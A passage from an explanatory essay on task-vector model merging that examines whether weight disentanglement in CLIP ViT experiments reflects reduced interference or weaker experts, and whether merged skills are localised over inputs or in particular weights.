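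Normalised accuracy rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% for ViT-B/32 and from 89.2% to 100.1% for ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues interpret a score of 100% as almost no interference between tasks. But the experts must have become weaker, as other experts did when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the tangent approximation to them. Dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the penalty lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 experts from about 91% to about 78%. Some of the apparent reduction in interference therefore comes from the experts' lower accuracy.

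It is also unclear whether perpendicular weight changes are what prevents interference. The penalty acts within each expert's updates, so two experts with identical updates could both satisfy it perfectly. In practice, it did make different task vectors more nearly perpendicular. But in the (a + b)x model, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) are exactly perpendicular and still interfere completely. To avoid interference, one task's vector has to be perpendicular to the gradient on the other task's inputs, which is (x, x) in that model.

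### Are the skills localised?

Researchers often describe disentangled skills as "localised". *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, the doctoral thesis of Favero (2025), who worked on the CLIP experiments, refers to directions in weight space that correspond to localised areas in function space. Here the localisation is over inputs, and does not mean that each skill has its own place in the network. A task vector for satellite photographs changes the network's outputs on satellite photographs but not on photographs of cars.

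Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. If one trains the tangent approximation on images x₁, …, xₙ, the output on a new image x changes by

β₁k(x₁, x) + … + βₙk(xₙ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

and the β's are numbers set by training. The output on x therefore stays the same if its gradient is perpendicular to the gradients on all the training images. They broke k down into its basic patterns over images (its eigenfunctions) for a ViT-B/32 trained on aerial photographs. The patterns it used were much stronger on aerial photographs than on cars. In a randomly initialised network the separation was far weaker. Such separation is enough to prevent interference in a linearised model but isn't strictly necessary, because overlapping patterns can also cancel out.

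None of this identifies particular weights or circuits, meaning groups of units that carry out a specific computation. For example, a model with weights a and b might output (a + b)² on task 1 and (a − b)³ on task 2. The task vector (1, 1) changes only the first output, and (1, −1) changes only the second, so the tasks are perfectly disentangled even though each vector changes both weights. The vectors sum to (2, 0), so b has its original value in the merged model. Both experts changed b, yet the merged model keeps both skills.

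Merging can also fail when each skill has its own weight, as in the (a + b)x model, where merging ruins both skills. Showing that a skill is located in particular weights would take a different experiment, such as resetting a chosen set of weights in a merged model to their base values and finding that performance drops on only one task.

Localisation over inputs is also harder to apply to language models. The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, which is reasonable when one task uses satellite photographs and the other uses photographs of cars. But a maths problem written in Spanish belongs to both the maths task and the Spanish task, and the two task vectors should act on it together.
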